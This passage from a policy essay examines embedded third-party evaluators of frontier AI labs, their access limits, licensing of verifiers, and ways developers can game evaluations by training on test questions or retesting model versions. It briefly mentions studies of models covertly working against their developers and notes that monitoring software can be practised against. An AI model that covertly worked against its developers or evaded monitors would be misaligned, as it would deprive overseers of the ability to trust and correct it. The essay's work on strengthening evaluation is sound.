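| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs permission to publish |
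| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
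| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The terms for Apollo Research show why the details of an agreement matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's announcement that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, so a careful reader would learn that information was missing but not that the monitor had been off.

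Critics mostly objected to limits on whom evaluators can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She argued that talking to staff helps outsiders find what they have missed. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from a safety job, said auditors needed employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI had set different terms for each evaluator and had the final say on much of what they could investigate. The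 magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told Boise State Public Radio that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Its head of assurance work, Lama Ahmad, said OpenAI was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models to the evaluators. ITPro quotes the company as saying the access lets evaluators look for failures OpenAI may not have anticipated.

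OpenAI's defence is reasonable for a four-month pilot, and narrow tasks can produce clearer results than an open-ended investigation. But an evaluator that speaks only to approved staff can't tell how many others would have said something different, so it could miss the problems that OpenAI most wants to hide or doesn't know about. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as voluntary progress with credible partners, but concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire apparently refused, which counts in favour of its independence.

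METR's broader access at Anthropic has weaknesses too. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

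Bank examiners also work for the government, and the bank doesn't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators should take no funding from the developer they assess. METR is using its own money, but Anthropic pays Accenture for the same kind of work.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluation. They asked developers to use several evaluation groups, give each the same access as their own safety staff, and give them full control over what they write. A buyer group could put those terms in a common contract. If it also assigned evaluators to developers, a developer could no longer reserve its widest access for the evaluators it found easiest to work with.

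### Licensed verifiers in competition

Governments are starting to set rules for evaluators. In autumn 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws. SB 813 establishes standards for "independent verification organisations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act, which has some support from both parties, would write testing requirements into federal law.

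A registry and professional standards can keep incompetent firms out of the market, but they don't remove payer bias, because a developer can still look for the most lenient firm on the registry. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. Both could be right, depending on how precisely the law describes the test.

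Fathom, the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman runs, has proposed a fuller system. The government would set the safety results it wants and license private verifiers to check them. Developers could volunteer to be checked, and those that obtained a certificate would gain partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence. Freedman argues that this would keep technical facts separate from political decisions. Competition between verifiers should also give them a reason to invent better tests.

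Scholl thinks licensed AI verifiers would compete on speed and price. Developers want little oversight, and he says some of their customers may too, since much of the harm from a bad AI system would fall on other people. Licensing might not prevent this, since the government had also certified the credit-rating agencies. He also doubts that the government would punish a large verifier severely. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying big accounting firms because so few are left. If there were three licensed AI verifiers, closing one would remove a third of the market.

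Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. This is a serious objection if every verifier gets an equal share of the work regardless of quality. A pool could avoid the problem by making verifiers compete on accuracy, as Gujarat's did when it linked their pay to the re-checks. Suppose three verifiers find 90%, 75% and 60% of the faults that a referee has planted in test models. The pool could give them 50%, 30% and 20% of the following year's work, and still decide at random which of them examines which developer. Verifiers would then earn more if they found more faults, and developers could not reward them for being lenient.

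The scheme depends on planted faults that resemble real ones, and verifiers would learn to look for whatever the referee tends to plant. They would also have little reason to study dangers that the referee had not considered. The pool could set aside part of its budget to pay verifiers that discover new kinds of fault.

### Buyers who train on the test

A developer that wants a good score can also cheat by obtaining the test questions and training its model on them until the model gives the answers the test rewards. In a test of dangerous skills, the developer would train the model to refuse or fail those particular questions. The model might then refuse 98% of the dangerous requests in the purchased suite, but only 70% of new requests of the same kind and difficulty.

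A developer can also get a favourable result by testing many versions of its model, much as it might by trying several auditors. This can happen unintentionally if engineers run the suite after every small change and keep the version that scores best. If each version of a faulty model has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes.

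Evaluators usually protect their questions by keeping them private and returning only the results. But the evaluator has to send each question to the model, and if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer could record it. The two sides could use a sealed computing environment that neither can read or change on its own. If that is too expensive, the evaluator should treat every question as exposed after its first use and keep enough new ones for the final test.

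A contract that bans training on the test questions should also ban training on close copies of them and on the model's answers. It should limit the number of official runs and require the developer to disclose them all. The evaluator can put a unique, meaningless string of characters in each buyer's copy of the test documents. If a later model can complete the string, the documents have probably reached its training data, and the evaluator knows whose copy leaked. A buyer could remove the string, so a model's failure to complete it proves little.

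### Buyers who want the dangerous parts

A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain information that would help somebody make one. A person could join a buyer group, or pose as a customer, mainly to obtain the questions and answers. Programs for testing cyberattack skills carry a similar risk. Monitoring software can also be misused, because someone with a private copy can practise avoiding it.

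The group could give members different levels of access to a test. Most members need to know only what the test covers, how well it works and how a model scored. Paying for a test should not automatically entitle a member to see its contents.

| Material | Who could receive it |
|---|---|
| General description and known weaknesses | Anyone |
| Scores | The developer tested, and whoever the contract names |
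| Questions | Named reviewers with a stated need, at the evaluator's premises |
| Answers and detailed methods | The few specialists who write and mark the test |

For the two most sensitive levels, the evaluator should confirm each reviewer's identity and employer, ask why a score would not be enough, and require two people to approve the request. Reviewers should not take copies away, and the evaluator should record what each reviewer opens. Permission should end when a reviewer changes jobs. A government may have a legitimate reason to see more than a company does, but the same rules should apply to its staff, who could otherwise pass a defensive test to colleagues who develop weapons.

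Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find a bad test. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality. If the test questions contain dangerous material, the group could pay a rival evaluator with the right security arrangements to inspect them and publish an opinion of the test without reproducing the questions. The group's manager should choose that reviewer, since an evaluator that picked its own could choose a lenient one.
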